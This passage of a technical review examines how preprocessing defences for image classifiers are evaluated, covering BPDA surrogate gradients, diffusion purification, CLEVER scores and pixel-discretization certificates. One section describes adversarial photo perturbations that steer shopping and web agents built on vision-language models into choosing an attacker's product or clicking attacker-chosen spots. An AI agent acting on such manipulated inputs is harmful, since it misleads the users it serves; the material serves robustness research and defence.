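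A successful BPDA attack is more informative than a failed one. A poor surrogate weakens the attack, so if the attack succeeds anyway, the pipeline is fragile. A failure could mean either that the pipeline is robust or that the surrogate is bad. Athalye and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry for attacks in general, where an attacker needs only one method that works but a defender has to show that none does. Running the pipeline on the adversarial example confirms a successful attack, but a robustness estimate built on BPDA gradients, such as the later version of CLEVER, has no such check.

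Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) showed how much a bad surrogate can distort an evaluation. This 2019 defence applies a random sequence of blurs, crops, colour changes, compression and other operations. Its designers attacked it with BPDA, and their surrogates were small neural networks trained to imitate each operation. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt the defence and compared those learned surrogates with other gradients. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an l∞ limit of 16/255 and 40 attack steps, and averaged over random draws. The table shows accuracy.

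| Operations in the defence | No attack | Exact gradient | Learned surrogate | Identity | Exact where possible, learned elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21, all differentiable | 87.43% | 26.06% | 65.28% | 41.25% | – |
| 26, some non-differentiable | 88.10% | – | 52.32% | 36.49% | 25.24% |

The first row is the cleaner test because every operation has an exact gradient. The defence seemed to keep 65% accuracy when the attack used the learned surrogates, but the same attack with exact gradients reduced it to 26%. Even the identity, which does not imitate a blur or a crop, gave a much stronger attack than the trained networks.

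Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of the surrogate network could depend only on input pixels up to about 11 positions away, so the network could not imitate a crop, which moves pixels much further in an image 224 pixels wide. The designers' training procedure used untouched images, but during an attack the surrogate receives images that other operations have already changed. Training may also have stopped at a poor fit, and one inaccurate gradient in a chain of operations can make the whole product inaccurate.

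A more basic problem is that training compares the surrogate's outputs with the real ones, but the attack uses its slopes. A surrogate can therefore match the outputs closely and still give the attack misleading gradients. For example, x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11.

An attack can fail even when exact gradients are available. Sitawarin and colleagues built a version of the defence from differentiable operations only and tuned it for robustness. The standard EOT attack reduced its accuracy on Imagenette only to 70.79%. Their own attack, which used a different loss function and an optimiser better suited to noisy gradients, reduced it to 6.34%. They recommend that designers of random defences use only differentiable operations, nearly the opposite of what Guo and colleagues had advised, so that others can at least test the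 defences properly.

### Purification: the gradient changes the verdict

Diffusion-based purification, a more elaborate preprocessor, adds random noise to an image to try to remove the adversarial perturbation along with the noise. It does the removal with a diffusion model, a generative network that denoises in many small steps. Each step is differentiable, but backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of every step, which can take too much memory. Many evaluators therefore treated BPDA, which needs no gradient through the purifier, as the strongest practical attack.

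Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, avoided the memory problem by having the diffusion model remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. This shorter process fits in memory, so ordinary backpropagation works. Its gradient only approximates the gradient of the full purifier, but it comes from the same denoising network. The results below show accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ limit of 8/255. The first three defences are the diffusion-type purifiers, and DISCO uses a different kind of network.

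| Defence | BPDA | Gradient through the defence |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

The choice of gradient also changed the ranking. Under BPDA, GDMP looked almost 9 percentage points more robust than ADP, but with the better gradients it was more than 9 points less robust. A ranking of defences by their accuracy under BPDA therefore partly reflects how badly the surrogate fits each one.

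DiffPure's original evaluation used the adjoint method, which is more sophisticated than BPDA. It recovers the gradient by solving a differential equation backwards, which saves memory but depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. In Lee and Kim's test, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy against attacks using this method, far above the 46.84% in the table. Gradient error also made SODEF, another defence originally evaluated with the adjoint method, appear to raise the classifier's accuracy under attack from 53.69% to 57.76%. With exact backpropagation, the attack reduced accuracy to 49.28%, lower than without the defence.

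The result also depended on how the attacker used the gradient. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy. The lower figure came from combining averaging over draws with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the image back inside the limit after each one.

Even 46.84% is only an upper limit on DiffPure's accuracy under the worst attack. *ADBM* (2024) notes that the shortened process does not give the full gradient. Another group had computed the full gradient by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, but *ADBM* judges that that group's attack used too few steps or too few random draws. BPDA is still used to compare purifiers. *PurSAMERE* (2026) proposes a new purifier and compares it with rivals under 20 BPDA steps, with and without averaging over ten runs. It reports that the new purifier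 outperforms all of them, with an average accuracy under attack of 66.23% across three norms. Such a lead is weak evidence, given the reversal between GDMP and ADP.

### Preprocessing defences in 2025 and 2026

For plain image classifiers, recent tests confirm the 2018 finding on JPEG. *DRIFT* reports results for four ImageNet networks at an l∞ limit of 4/255. With JPEG at quality 50, the networks kept between 19% and 41% accuracy under PGD when the attacker ignored the compression, but all four fell to 0% when the attacker used BPDA with averaging.

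The same paper shows why BPDA is the wrong tool for a preprocessor that has a good gradient. *DRIFT*'s filters are differentiable, and on a ResNet an attack through their real gradients left 53.78% accuracy. Adding BPDA raised accuracy to 60.19%, and accuracy rose on the other three networks too. The relevant figure is 53.78%, not the 60.19% that the paper presents as the result against an adaptive attacker. AutoAttack with the real gradients reduced accuracy further, to 50.12%.

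In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler design that adds Gaussian noise to the image and then applies a bilateral filter many times. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving less weight to those that are far away or differently coloured, so it smooths surfaces but keeps edges. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, their best network kept 74.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly above the previous record of 73.71%. When AutoAttack averaged over the noise, accuracy fell to 73.00%, below that record. A network of the same size without the preprocessor kept 71.41%, so the preprocessor may still help, but the two networks were trained on different data.

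Stalder and colleagues also built a BPDA attack tailored to their preprocessor. The attack computes perturbations on images that have passed through the filter but not the noise. The preprocessor still helped under this attack, but its especially large advantage at bigger perturbations disappeared, and they suspect that the filter had been masking gradients there. They take the remaining gain as a sign of real robustness. The tailored attack is a weak basis for that conclusion, because in a separate test on ten ImageNet classes, every variant, including the network with no preprocessor, was more accurate under it than under the ordinary averaging attack.

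The newest setting for these defences is software agents that read a screen and act on it. A seller on a shopping site can alter a product photo so that a customer's agent picks that product. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, did this with changes of at most 8/255 to one of five photos. An agent built on Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, chose the attacker's product 93.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% for unaltered photos. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the rate to 21.6%, close to the rate for unaltered photos. But when Seip and Hein optimised the photo through a differentiable version of JPEG, the rate rose to 53.3%. Compression therefore does not stop an attacker who knows about it, and it is unclear whether it offers even partial protection, since a better attack might raise the rate further.

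This result is a reason to be cautious about the defence results in *MissClick*, in which Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked models that turn an instruction and a screenshot into a mouse click. JPEG and blurring reduced the rate of wrong clicks from over 70% to between 13% and 21%, and the rate of clicks on a place chosen by the attacker from 45% or more to under 5%. Ran and Zhao label the test as non-adaptive because they never optimised the attack through either operation. The low rates therefore apply to an attacker who does not know about the preprocessing and are not an upper bound for one who does. By contrast, *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) reports an attack on web agents that still succeeded more than 75% of the time after JPEG, blurring or moderate noise, which shows that those defences failed without further analysis of gradients.

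Lin and colleagues ran the most careful of these tests, in November 2026, on 60 pages of a simulated shop. The attacker could change one product photo by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable. When the attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence, the agent chose correctly on 40.0% of pages with JPEG compression at quality 60. BPDA through the compression reduced this to 8.3%. With random noise as the defence, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. Accuracy was much higher with a diffusion purifier, at 87.5% before BPDA and 57.5% after, and a stronger setting of the purifier kept it at 80.8%.

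An attacker can benefit without knowing the exact compression settings. In another experiment, on questions about text in photographs, Lin and colleagues prepared perturbations to survive JPEG at qualities from 60 to 95. When the images were compressed at quality 20, the agent's accuracy was still 66.9%. Adding one perturbation prepared for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered it to 57.1%, so part of the apparent robustness arose because the attacker had not prepared for the setting tested.

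Lin and colleagues call their figures for the diffusion purifiers upper bounds on the true accuracy, because the attacker's gradient must pass through the denoiser and fresh noise at every step. They also ran the attack for three times as many steps to see whether it had converged, and checked that accuracy did not rise when the attacker could make larger changes. Such checks can expose a broken attack, but they cannot rule out a better one that would lower the reported accuracies of 57.5% and 80.8%.

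## CLEVER with BPDA on an ImageNet network

In October 2018, Weng and colleagues used BPDA's substitute gradient to extend CLEVER to non-differentiable preprocessing, and tested it on a large ImageNet network with two preprocessors. Running the pipeline can confirm that an attack works, but it cannot confirm a CLEVER score. The score's usefulness therefore depends on whether the substitute gradients accurately reflect how the pipeline's output changes with its input.

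### The procedure

To score a pipeline f(h(x)) at an image x₀ against one rival class, Weng and colleagues change only the sampling step of CLEVER:

1. Draw a random point x from the ball around x₀.
2. Run the real preprocessor on it to get h(x).
3. Compute the gradient of f's margin at h(x) by backpropagation, and stop there, as if h were the identity.
4. Record the dual norm of this gradient as one sample of the pipeline's slope.

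The rest of CLEVER is unchanged. Weng and colleagues justify the third step by noting that h(x₀) is usually close to x₀.

In the earlier one-pixel example, the classifier has margin 5.6 − 8z, x₀ = 0.45, and inputs are rounded to 1 bit. Every sample rounds to 0 or 1, and the slope of f has magnitude 8 at both, so L = 8 with no sampling error. The network receives h(x₀) = 0, where the margin is 5.6, so the score is 5.6/8 = 0.7, but the pipeline's robust radius is 0.05.

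The pipeline's margin should be computed at h(x₀), as in this example. The sampler in the released code, Weng and Zhang's *estimate_gradient_norm.py* (2017), computes the margin on whatever image the calling script passes in and applies the preprocessor only to the random samples. If the script passes x₀, the score is the margin of an unprocessed image divided by the slopes at processed ones. In the example, the score would be 2/8 = 0.25, still five times too high.

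The released code also differs from the published method in ways that affect the score. For l2 scores, the released sampler spreads the points' distances from the image evenly between 0 and 3, instead of drawing points uniformly from a ball of radius 5. About 5% of the points therefore lie within 0.14 of the image, where uniform sampling would put almost none.

Weng and Zhang's scoring script, *clever.py*, divides the margin by L but never caps the result at R. If every sampled gradient were zero, as for a staircase without BPDA, the quotient would be infinite. The script also tries seven starting values for the Weibull fit and keeps the fit with the best p-value, which favours high pass rates on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It penalises large values of the shape parameter c to stop the fit from diverging. Smaller values of c tend to place the end-point closer to the largest observation,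 so the penalty can make the score less conservative.

### The DenseNet experiment

The network was a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet. Weng and colleagues chose 100 validation images at random and skipped any that the network misclassified. For each remaining image they computed first-order l2 scores against three rival classes, using 200 batches of 1,024 samples, or 204,800 gradients per score.

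They tested two of the preprocessors that Guo and colleagues had studied as ImageNet defences. The first reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 by setting the five lowest bits to zero. The second was JPEG compression at quality 75. The table gives average scores, with the change from the plain network in brackets, and the average distortion that the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack needed on the same images.

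| Rival class | CW distortion (l2) | Score, no preprocessor | Score, 3-bit colour | Score, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.206 | 0.142 | 0.102 (−28%) | 0.115 (−19%) |
| Random | 0.528 | 0.356 | 0.262 (−26%) | 0.278 (−22%) |
| Lowest score | 0.661 | 0.447 | 0.347 (−22%) | 0.363 (−19%) |

For the plain network, the average score is 67% to 69% of the CW distortion for all three classes, compared with 14% to 26% in the same paper's CIFAR-10 experiment. With a preprocessor, the average score falls in all six cases. The order of the rival classes stays the same, and the runner-up is always the easiest target.

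The experiment shows that the staircase function no longer inflates the score. With 3-bit colour, the average scores lie between 0.10 and 0.35, in the same range as the plain network's.

Weng and colleagues also infer that the preprocessors add nothing to the model's "intrinsic" robustness, because the scores "do not noticeably increase".

### What "intrinsic" robustness means

The paper never defines "intrinsic" robustness, but it contrasts it with the false security that comes from gradient masking. This suggests the term means the robustness that remains once an evaluator can get around the masking, which would be the robust radius of the pipeline. The procedure instead estimates how far the image that reaches the network would have to move from h(x₀) before f changed its prediction. In the one-pixel example, 0.7 is the correct value for that distance, since the network received 0 and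 f switches class at 0.7.

The two quantities can differ in either direction. For example, a network f with margin 0.4 − 8z, where z is the pixel value it receives, changes its prediction on a black pixel (x₀ = 0) when z reaches 0.05. With 1-bit rounding in front of it, f receives 0 until the pixel reaches 0.5, so the robust radius is ten times larger. The CLEVER score is 0.4/8 = 0.05 in both cases.

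A score that fails to rise is therefore poor evidence that a preprocessor adds no robustness. Rounding might help mainly by absorbing small changes, but the score cannot reflect this because the third step of the procedure assumes that h passes every change through at its original size. On the code page, huanzhang12 tells users to expect "roughly the same CLEVER score" with a preprocessor, on the grounds that preprocessors do not increase intrinsic robustness and BPDA can break them. This prediction assumes the experiment's conclusion. The claim that BPDA breaks such preprocessors is well supported, but by Athalye and colleagues' attacks rather than by these scores.

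The falls of 19% to 28% are too consistent to dismiss as noise. Taken at face value, they would mean that both preprocessors make the network easier to fool. Either the margins shrank or the gradients grew, but the paper reports only the ratio of the two. If the margins stayed the same, the estimated L must have risen by roughly 23% to 39%. One plausible cause is that DenseNet-121 was trained on ordinary photographs rather than preprocessed ones. Setting the five lower bits to zero darkens an image by about 15 grey levels on average, if its values are evenly spread, and replaces smooth shading with bands.

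The same truncation weakens the premise that h(x₀) is close to x₀. The two images look alike, but they are typically about 27 apart in the l2 norm, again assuming evenly spread values. That is about 40 times the largest average CW distortion in the table, so the approximation is very poor on the scale the score uses to measure robustness.

### A bound that does hold for the pipeline

A limit on the slope of f can still yield a certificate for f(h(x)), provided there is also a limit on how far h can move its output. Let D(r) be the largest distance between h(x) and h(x₀) over all images x within r of x₀, and let L be the largest dual norm of f's gradient within D(r) of h(x₀). Applying the first-order bound to f, starting from h(x₀), gives

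m(h(x)) ≥ m(h(x₀)) − L·D(r).

The prediction therefore holds for every perturbation of size up to r if

L·D(r) < m(h(x₀)).

The argument doesn't use the derivative of h, so h can have any number of discontinuities. With no preprocessor, D(r) = r and the condition reduces to r < m(x₀)/L. CLEVER with BPDA keeps that formula for the pipeline, which amounts to assuming D(r) = r.

With the true D(r), the new condition gives the exact answer in both one-pixel examples. At x₀ = 0.45, D(r) is 0 until r reaches 0.05 and then jumps to 1. Since 8 × 1 exceeds the margin of 5.6, the certificate is 0.05. For the black pixel, D(r) stays at 0 until r reaches 0.5, and the certificate is 0.5.

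For an image with many pixels, the simplest limit on D(r) is the earlier one for rounding, r + s√d in the l2 norm, where s is the spacing of the levels. It holds for truncation too. Here s = 32/255, because clearing five bits leaves only every 32nd grey level, and d = 150,528. The extra term s√d is then about 49, and the condition becomes

m(h(x₀))/L > r + 49.

The average scores with 3-bit colour, which estimate the left-hand side of the condition, lie between 0.10 and 0.35. The condition therefore fails by a factor of at least 140 even when r = 0, so no perturbation, however small, is certified. L would also have to hold across a ball of radius 49, where its true value is probably larger than near the image.

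Switching to the l∞ norm removes the √d, but the bound still isn't useful. Outputs can then differ by at most r + s, so m(h(x₀))/L would have to exceed 0.125. As a rough guide, the code page lists l∞ scores of 0.0006 to 0.0029 for one photograph of a bustard on an ImageNet ResNet-50 without a preprocessor. The required 0.125 is more than 40 times the largest of these scores.

### Gradients in the wrong places

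CLEVER with BPDA measures gradients only at outputs of h. The mean value theorem requires gradients along the segment between h(x₀) and h(x), and a quantizer never outputs most of the points on that segment. Even a perfect search over those outputs would therefore not find the right L.

Suppose the margin of f is 1 − 6z² + 4z³, which falls from 1 at z = 0 to −1 at z = 1 and has zero slope at both ends. With 1-bit rounding, the network receives only 0 or 1, so every gradient that BPDA returns is zero and the score returns to its cap, R, even though the prediction changes as soon as the pixel crosses 0.5. The steepest slope between 0 and 1 has magnitude 3, and with L = 3 the sound condition correctly certifies a radius of 0.05 for x₀ = 0.45. BPDA therefore fixes the staircase problem only when the network has an informative slope at the quantization levels. DenseNet-121 evidently does, since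 its scores were finite and small, but the method does not guarantee this.

CLEVER also measures gradients at points farther from h(x₀) than the sampling radius. A random perturbation of l2 length 3, the largest that the released sampler uses, shifts each value of the image by about two grey levels. If grey levels are evenly spread, this pushes around 4% of the values into a neighbouring bin, and each of them moves by 32 levels. CLEVER then measures the gradient at an image about 10 away from h(x₀), more than three times the distance between the original sample and x₀, and the procedure's final formula leaves out this expansion.

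### One grey level in, 32 grey levels out

The s√d term assumes that every value in the image crosses a threshold at once, which a small perturbation usually cannot cause. Analyzing a more realistic case requires knowing the scale of the inputs, because a score of 0.102 is a much larger fraction of the pixel range if pixels run from 0 to 1 than if they run from 0 to 255.

The loading code in *setup_imagenet.py*, which Zhang and Carlini adapted from a TensorFlow example, divides each pixel value by 255 and subtracts 0.5. Pixels therefore run from −0.5 to 0.5, one grey level is 1/255, and distances are the same as on a scale from 0 to 1. For DenseNet, the prediction function converts the image back to the range 0 to 255, subtracts the average colour and multiplies by 0.017. The sampler differentiates through these steps, so its gradients are with respect to the image before conversion. If it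 had taken gradients with respect to the converted image, all distances would have been about 4.3 times as large.

The following calculation is not from the paper. With the five lower bits set to zero, grey level 31 becomes 0 and grey level 32 stays at 32. A change of 1/255 that crosses the edge of a bin therefore becomes a change of 32/255 after preprocessing. Changing 650 such values by one level each gives an l2 perturbation of √650/255, or 0.10, just below the average runner-up score of 0.102. The image that reaches the network changes by 32 times as much, or 3.2.

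An attacker could easily find 650 values to change. Fourteen grey levels lie next to the seven thresholds, and if the image's values were spread evenly across all grey levels, about 8,200 of the 150,528 would be at one of those 14. Values in real photographs are spread less evenly, but 650 is only 0.4% of the total.

This shows that the score is not a proven bound for the pipeline, but not that an attack exists. The attacker does not control the direction of each jump, because a value at level 31 can only jump up and a value at level 32 can only jump down. The network f may also hardly react to the pixels that can jump. Truncation itself moves a typical image by 27, and colour reduction is usable only because networks tolerate most moves of that size.

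A linear model still gives reason to doubt the score. Suppose the margin of f is 0.102 times L, as a score of 0.102 implies, and the gradient has norm L everywhere and is spread evenly over all values. Each jump in the harmful direction then lowers the margin by about 0.00032 L, so around 320 jumps would change the prediction. These jumps take an l2 perturbation of 0.07, about a third less than the score. DenseNet-121 is not linear over jumps of an eighth of the pixel range, and only an attack on the real pipeline could show how accurate the linear model is.

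The factor of 32 also leads to a sound bound for attackers who must submit ordinary 8-bit images. Such an attacker changes a value by at least one grey level or not at all. One level can move the output by 32 levels, and larger changes are never amplified more than that. So D(r) is at most 32r in any norm, and the certificate is

m(h(x₀)) / (32L).

If the average scores were exact values of m(h(x₀))/L, this would give 0.0032 against the runner-up, 0.0082 against a random class and 0.0109 against the lowest-scoring class. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image has an l2 norm of 1/255, or 0.0039, so the bound against the runner-up certifies only the original image. The other two bounds cover one-level changes to at most four values for the random class and seven for the lowest-scoring class. A useful certificate would have to track which pixels can change bin, since most values in a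 photograph are many levels from a threshold.

JPEG has a similar weakness. The cosine transform preserves the l2 norm, so when one brightness coefficient with a quantization table entry of 16 crosses a rounding threshold, the decoded block changes by 16 grey levels in l2 norm. The decoder adds this change to red, green and blue alike, which raises the distance to about 0.11 on the unit scale. A far smaller perturbation can therefore move the network's input by nearly the runner-up score of 0.115 if it pushes a single coefficient across a threshold. An image of this size has about 50,000 brightness coefficients before compression.

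How much this matters depends on what the attacker can submit. The released code also offers PNG compression as a preprocessor. PNG is lossless, so in its usual 8-bit form it only rounds each value to the nearest grey level, much like Goodfellow's staircase with 255 steps. If the attacker can submit only 8-bit images, this h is the identity and a certificate for f carries over unchanged. If the attacker can also submit values between the grey levels, the crude limit is r + √d/255, or r + 1.52, and even the largest average score in the table, 0.447, is too small to certify anything.

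### The missing attack

The CW distortions are the only independent check in the experiment. The paper reports one per rival class and none for the pipelines with colour reduction or JPEG. The pipeline's score of 0.102 is therefore being compared with 0.206, an upper bound on the robust radius of what appears to be the plain network. Because preprocessing can increase or decrease the robust radius, checking that the pipeline's score is below 0.206 is not a meaningful test.

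A CW attack with BPDA could have tested the CLEVER scores, since any success at a distance below an image's own score would prove that score too high. Athalye and colleagues had already attacked both kinds of preprocessor this way. A failed attack would have been less conclusive, because the identity surrogate doesn't show which values are next to a threshold, so an ordinary BPDA attack can miss the smallest successful perturbations. An attack designed to find them would start with the values one grey level from a threshold whose jump across it lowers the margin most.

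Averages over at most 100 images can also hide individual errors, as they did for Inception-v3 in the original CLEVER experiments. The DenseNet results don't include a count of scores above the attack distortion or a measure of spread.

Weng and colleagues also had no true radius to compare with. No exact method can handle a network of this size, but they could have tested the combined method on a small network with coarse colours. A 20-pixel picture at 1 bit per pixel has about a million possible outputs, few enough to run f on each one and measure the distance from x₀ to the nearest one that changes the prediction. This test would have distinguished the error caused by sampling L from the error caused by treating h as the identity.

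### Later use and toolkits

The combined method has seen little use outside the code that introduced it, which moved to an IBM repository at the company's request. The later evaluations of JPEG, random transformations and purifiers described above used BPDA in attacks rather than with CLEVER.

General robustness toolkits contain the components for combining CLEVER with BPDA. The library that Nicolae and colleagues describe includes CLEVER, colour reduction and JPEG compression. ARES, another toolkit, defines colour reduction with a hand-written gradient in its bit depth reduction module, so software does not have to differentiate the rounding.

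Building the surrogate into the preprocessor is convenient, but it hides the substitution, because any method that requests the pipeline's gradient is given the surrogate's gradient without warning. If a user computes CLEVER on such a pipeline, the software can return an ordinary-looking score labeled as the pipeline's, even though the score is computed from the slopes of f and the calculation doesn't limit how far h can jump.

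## Pixel discretization: a certificate that needs no gradient

CLEVER with BPDA does not bound how far a perturbation can move the preprocessor's output. That bound is easy to compute when h processes each pixel separately, and *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses it to certify the whole pipeline f(h(x)). The method lists every image that h could output after a perturbation within a given budget, and runs f on each one. It needs no gradient or Lipschitz constant, so discontinuities in h don't invalidate the proof.

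### Codebooks

A pixel discretizer replaces each pixel with the nearest codeword from a fixed list, called the codebook. Bit-depth reduction is a special case in which the codewords are evenly spaced, whatever the images look like. Chen and colleagues give an example where this fails. Suppose each image is a single pixel, with values near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. Rounding to 1 bit sends both classes to 1, but a codebook of 0.6 and 1 keeps the classes distinct.

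Their main algorithm therefore fits the codebook to the training images. It counts how often each pixel value occurs, makes the most frequent value a codeword, discards every pixel within distance r of it, and repeats until it has k codewords. For colour images, each codeword is a three-channel colour. For MNIST, they use k = 2 and r = 0.6, which yields one dark and one light codeword.

### Listing what the network could receive

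Let the budget ε be the largest change the attacker may make to any single value, so this is a certificate in the l∞ norm. Take a pixel x whose nearest codeword is c*. A perturbation within the budget moves the pixel at most ε further from c* and at most ε closer to any other codeword c. So c can become the nearest only if

|x − c| ≤ |x − c*| + 2ε.

The certificate has three steps:

1. For each pixel, collect c* and every other codeword that passes this test.
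2. Form every image that takes one collected codeword at each pixel.
3. Run f on all these images. If it gives all of them the correct label, no perturbation within the budget can make the pipeline misclassify x₀.

Suppose the codewords are 0 and 1 and the budget is 0.1. A pixel at 0.30 is 0.30 from one codeword and 0.70 from the other. These distances differ by more than 0.20, twice the budget, so the pixel always becomes 0. A pixel at 0.45 is 0.45 and 0.55 away, a difference of only 0.10, so it can become either. If an image has ten such pixels and no others can change codeword, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions after preprocessing. Running f on these 1,024 images checks all of the infinitely many perturbations up to 0.1.

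The printed definition uses "<" where the test above uses "≤", so it leaves out exact ties. For example, grey level 102 of 255 is exactly 0.4, and raising it by 0.1 gives 0.5, which the paper's formula for bit-depth reduction rounds up to 1. With the strict inequality, the certificate would wrongly count that pixel as fixed.

With two grey codewords the test is exact. The attacker can change each pixel independently, so some allowed perturbation produces every listed image, and any listed image that is labelled wrongly gives a real adversarial example. With more codewords, the list can include images that no allowed perturbation produces. For example, with codewords at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 and a budget of 0.08, a pixel at 0.45 can fall only to 0.37, which still rounds to 0.4. But its distance to 0.3 is 0.15, which is less than 0.05 + 0.16, so the test counts 0.3 as reachable. The certificate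 is still valid but stricter than necessary.

### How far the list goes on MNIST

Chen and colleagues ran the certificate on all 10,000 MNIST test images. They gave up on any image with more possible versions than a cap, which they lowered for the larger budgets.

| Budget (l∞) | Certified | Some version misclassified | Too many versions | Cap on versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0% | 1 |
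| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% | 2³⁰ |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% | 2³⁰ |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% | 2²⁶ |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% | 2²⁵ |
| 0.25 | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% | 2²⁵ |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% | 2²⁵ |

At a budget of 0.10, the pipeline's true accuracy under the worst possible attack is between 96.43% and 97.73%, ignoring ties, because the test is exact for two codewords. The best certified accuracy that Chen and colleagues cite for other methods at this budget is 94.18%.

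Above 0.10, the certified share falls sharply, almost entirely because the method stops before checking every version of an image, not because it finds adversarial examples. The share of images for which it finds a misclassified version also falls, for the same reason. Each additional pixel that can change its codeword doubles the number of versions to check, and a cap of 2³⁰ already allows about a billion network runs per image. Part of the drop comes from the lower caps, which stop the method at 26 or 25 changeable pixels instead of 30.

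The certificate is therefore not very informative about robustness at a budget of 0.30. A BPDA attack at that budget left an adversarially trained network with this codebook at 97.24% accuracy, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 4.31% and 97.24%.

The paper also estimates the certified share for MNIST-like images in general. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. For 10,000 images and 99% confidence, the margin is 1.5 percentage points. Subtracting it from the measured shares gives 94.9% at a budget of 0.10 and 2.8% at 0.30. Chen and colleagues instead multiply the shares by 0.985 and report 94.97% and 4.24%. The difference hardly matters at 0.10, but the inequality does not support the 4.24% reported at 0.30.

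### Photographs

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy under attack for colour-depth reduction on several datasets. Their BPDA attack used a smooth approximation of the rounding as the surrogate instead of the identity. This approximation is a weighted average of all the codewords, with nearby ones weighted most. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images and then under attack, for networks that had not been retrained on reduced images.

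| Dataset and training | Budget (l∞) | No reduction | 8 levels | 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 99.17% / 0.00% | – | 98.76% / 75.39% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 98.40% / 92.72% | – | 98.18% / 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2/255 | 95.01% / 4.20% | 83.66% / 9.12% | 38.30% / 18.05% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 87.25% / 45.50% | 86.51% / 46.80% | 74.59% / 34.30% |
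| ImageNet, ordinary | 1/255 | 94.50% / 27.50% | 88.10% / 30.80% | 50.80% / 24.40% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 4/255 | 96.40% / 5.20% | 94.00% / 12.90% | 56.20% / 11.90% |

On MNIST, two levels barely reduce clean accuracy and greatly improve accuracy under attack. On the photographs, eight levels bring small gains under attack, and two levels ruin clean accuracy. Even the small gains may be overstated, because the attack took only one step on the ordinary ImageNet network and ten on the adversarially trained one. A longer attack would probably lower these figures. Fitting the codebook to the data made little difference. With 300 fitted colours, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 46.90% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.50% without discretization.

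Chen and colleagues trace this to a conflict between accuracy and separation. If codewords are far apart, few pixels lie near a boundary, so an attacker can change little. But the codewords must also represent the image well enough to classify it, and varied images need many closely spaced codewords. In their one-pixel example, the range from 0 to 1 consists of m narrow bands that alternate between two classes. With far fewer than m codewords, pixels from both classes map to the same codeword, and no classifier can tell them apart. About m codewords are enough to separate the classes, but then a small change moves a pixel to the next codeword and into the other class.

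They also prove that discretization works when the pixels do form separate clusters. In their model, every pixel is a true codeword plus a little noise. Suppose the true codewords are 0.8 apart, the noise is at most 0.1, and the algorithm estimates each codeword to within 0.05. An attack that moves a pixel by just under 0.25 leaves it less than 0.4 from its own estimated codeword and more than 0.4 from any other, so the discretized image does not change. The network only has to tolerate the small errors in the estimated codewords. MNIST comes close to this model because nearly all its pixels are almost black or almost white. CIFAR-10's training set has about four million distinct colours, with no visible gaps between clusters.

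With a codebook of 300 colours, the median CIFAR-10 image has about 300²⁷⁶ possible versions, a number with 684 digits. This is equivalent to four or five reachable colours for a typical pixel. The median MNIST image has far fewer versions, 2⁴⁷ or about 140 trillion by the paper's formula. The paper's text gives this median as 47, but that is the number of pixels that can change their codeword. The 47 must be for a budget of at least 0.20, since at 0.15 most images had no more than 26 such pixels.

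There may be too many versions to list, but that does not show that any of them fools the network. To argue that some do, Chen and colleagues assume that an ordinarily trained network has tiny regions of other classes scattered all around each image. This assumption is plausible because such networks are easy to attack, but it is unproven, and it is less plausible for networks trained to be robust. They therefore conclude that discretization is unlikely to protect a fragile network on complex images.

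Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020), in *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, replied that a single photograph may have well-separated colours even if the dataset as a whole does not. For example, a stop sign is mostly red and white. They therefore compute a new codebook for every image. To show that this can help, they recolour MNIST digits using every pair of grey levels at least w apart, and split each image at the midpoint between its darkest and lightest pixels. A perturbation smaller than w/4 shifts the midpoint and each pixel by less than w/4. Both colours start at least w/2 from the midpoint, so no pixel changes sides. With any fixed codebook, some of these images have pixels that switch to a different codebook entry when changed by a single grey level.

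This proof covers two-coloured digits. For photographs, Feng and colleagues report only attack results. Combined with blurring and retraining, their method raised accuracy under l2 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 20.15% to 38.46%, and under l∞ attacks on satellite images from 43.89% to 53.33%. These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, obtained with BPDA using the identity as a surrogate for the discretization. Chen and colleagues' certificate, as it stands, cannot give lower bounds here, because the attacker now influences the codebook and the pixels no longer vary independently.

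### Intervals instead of lists

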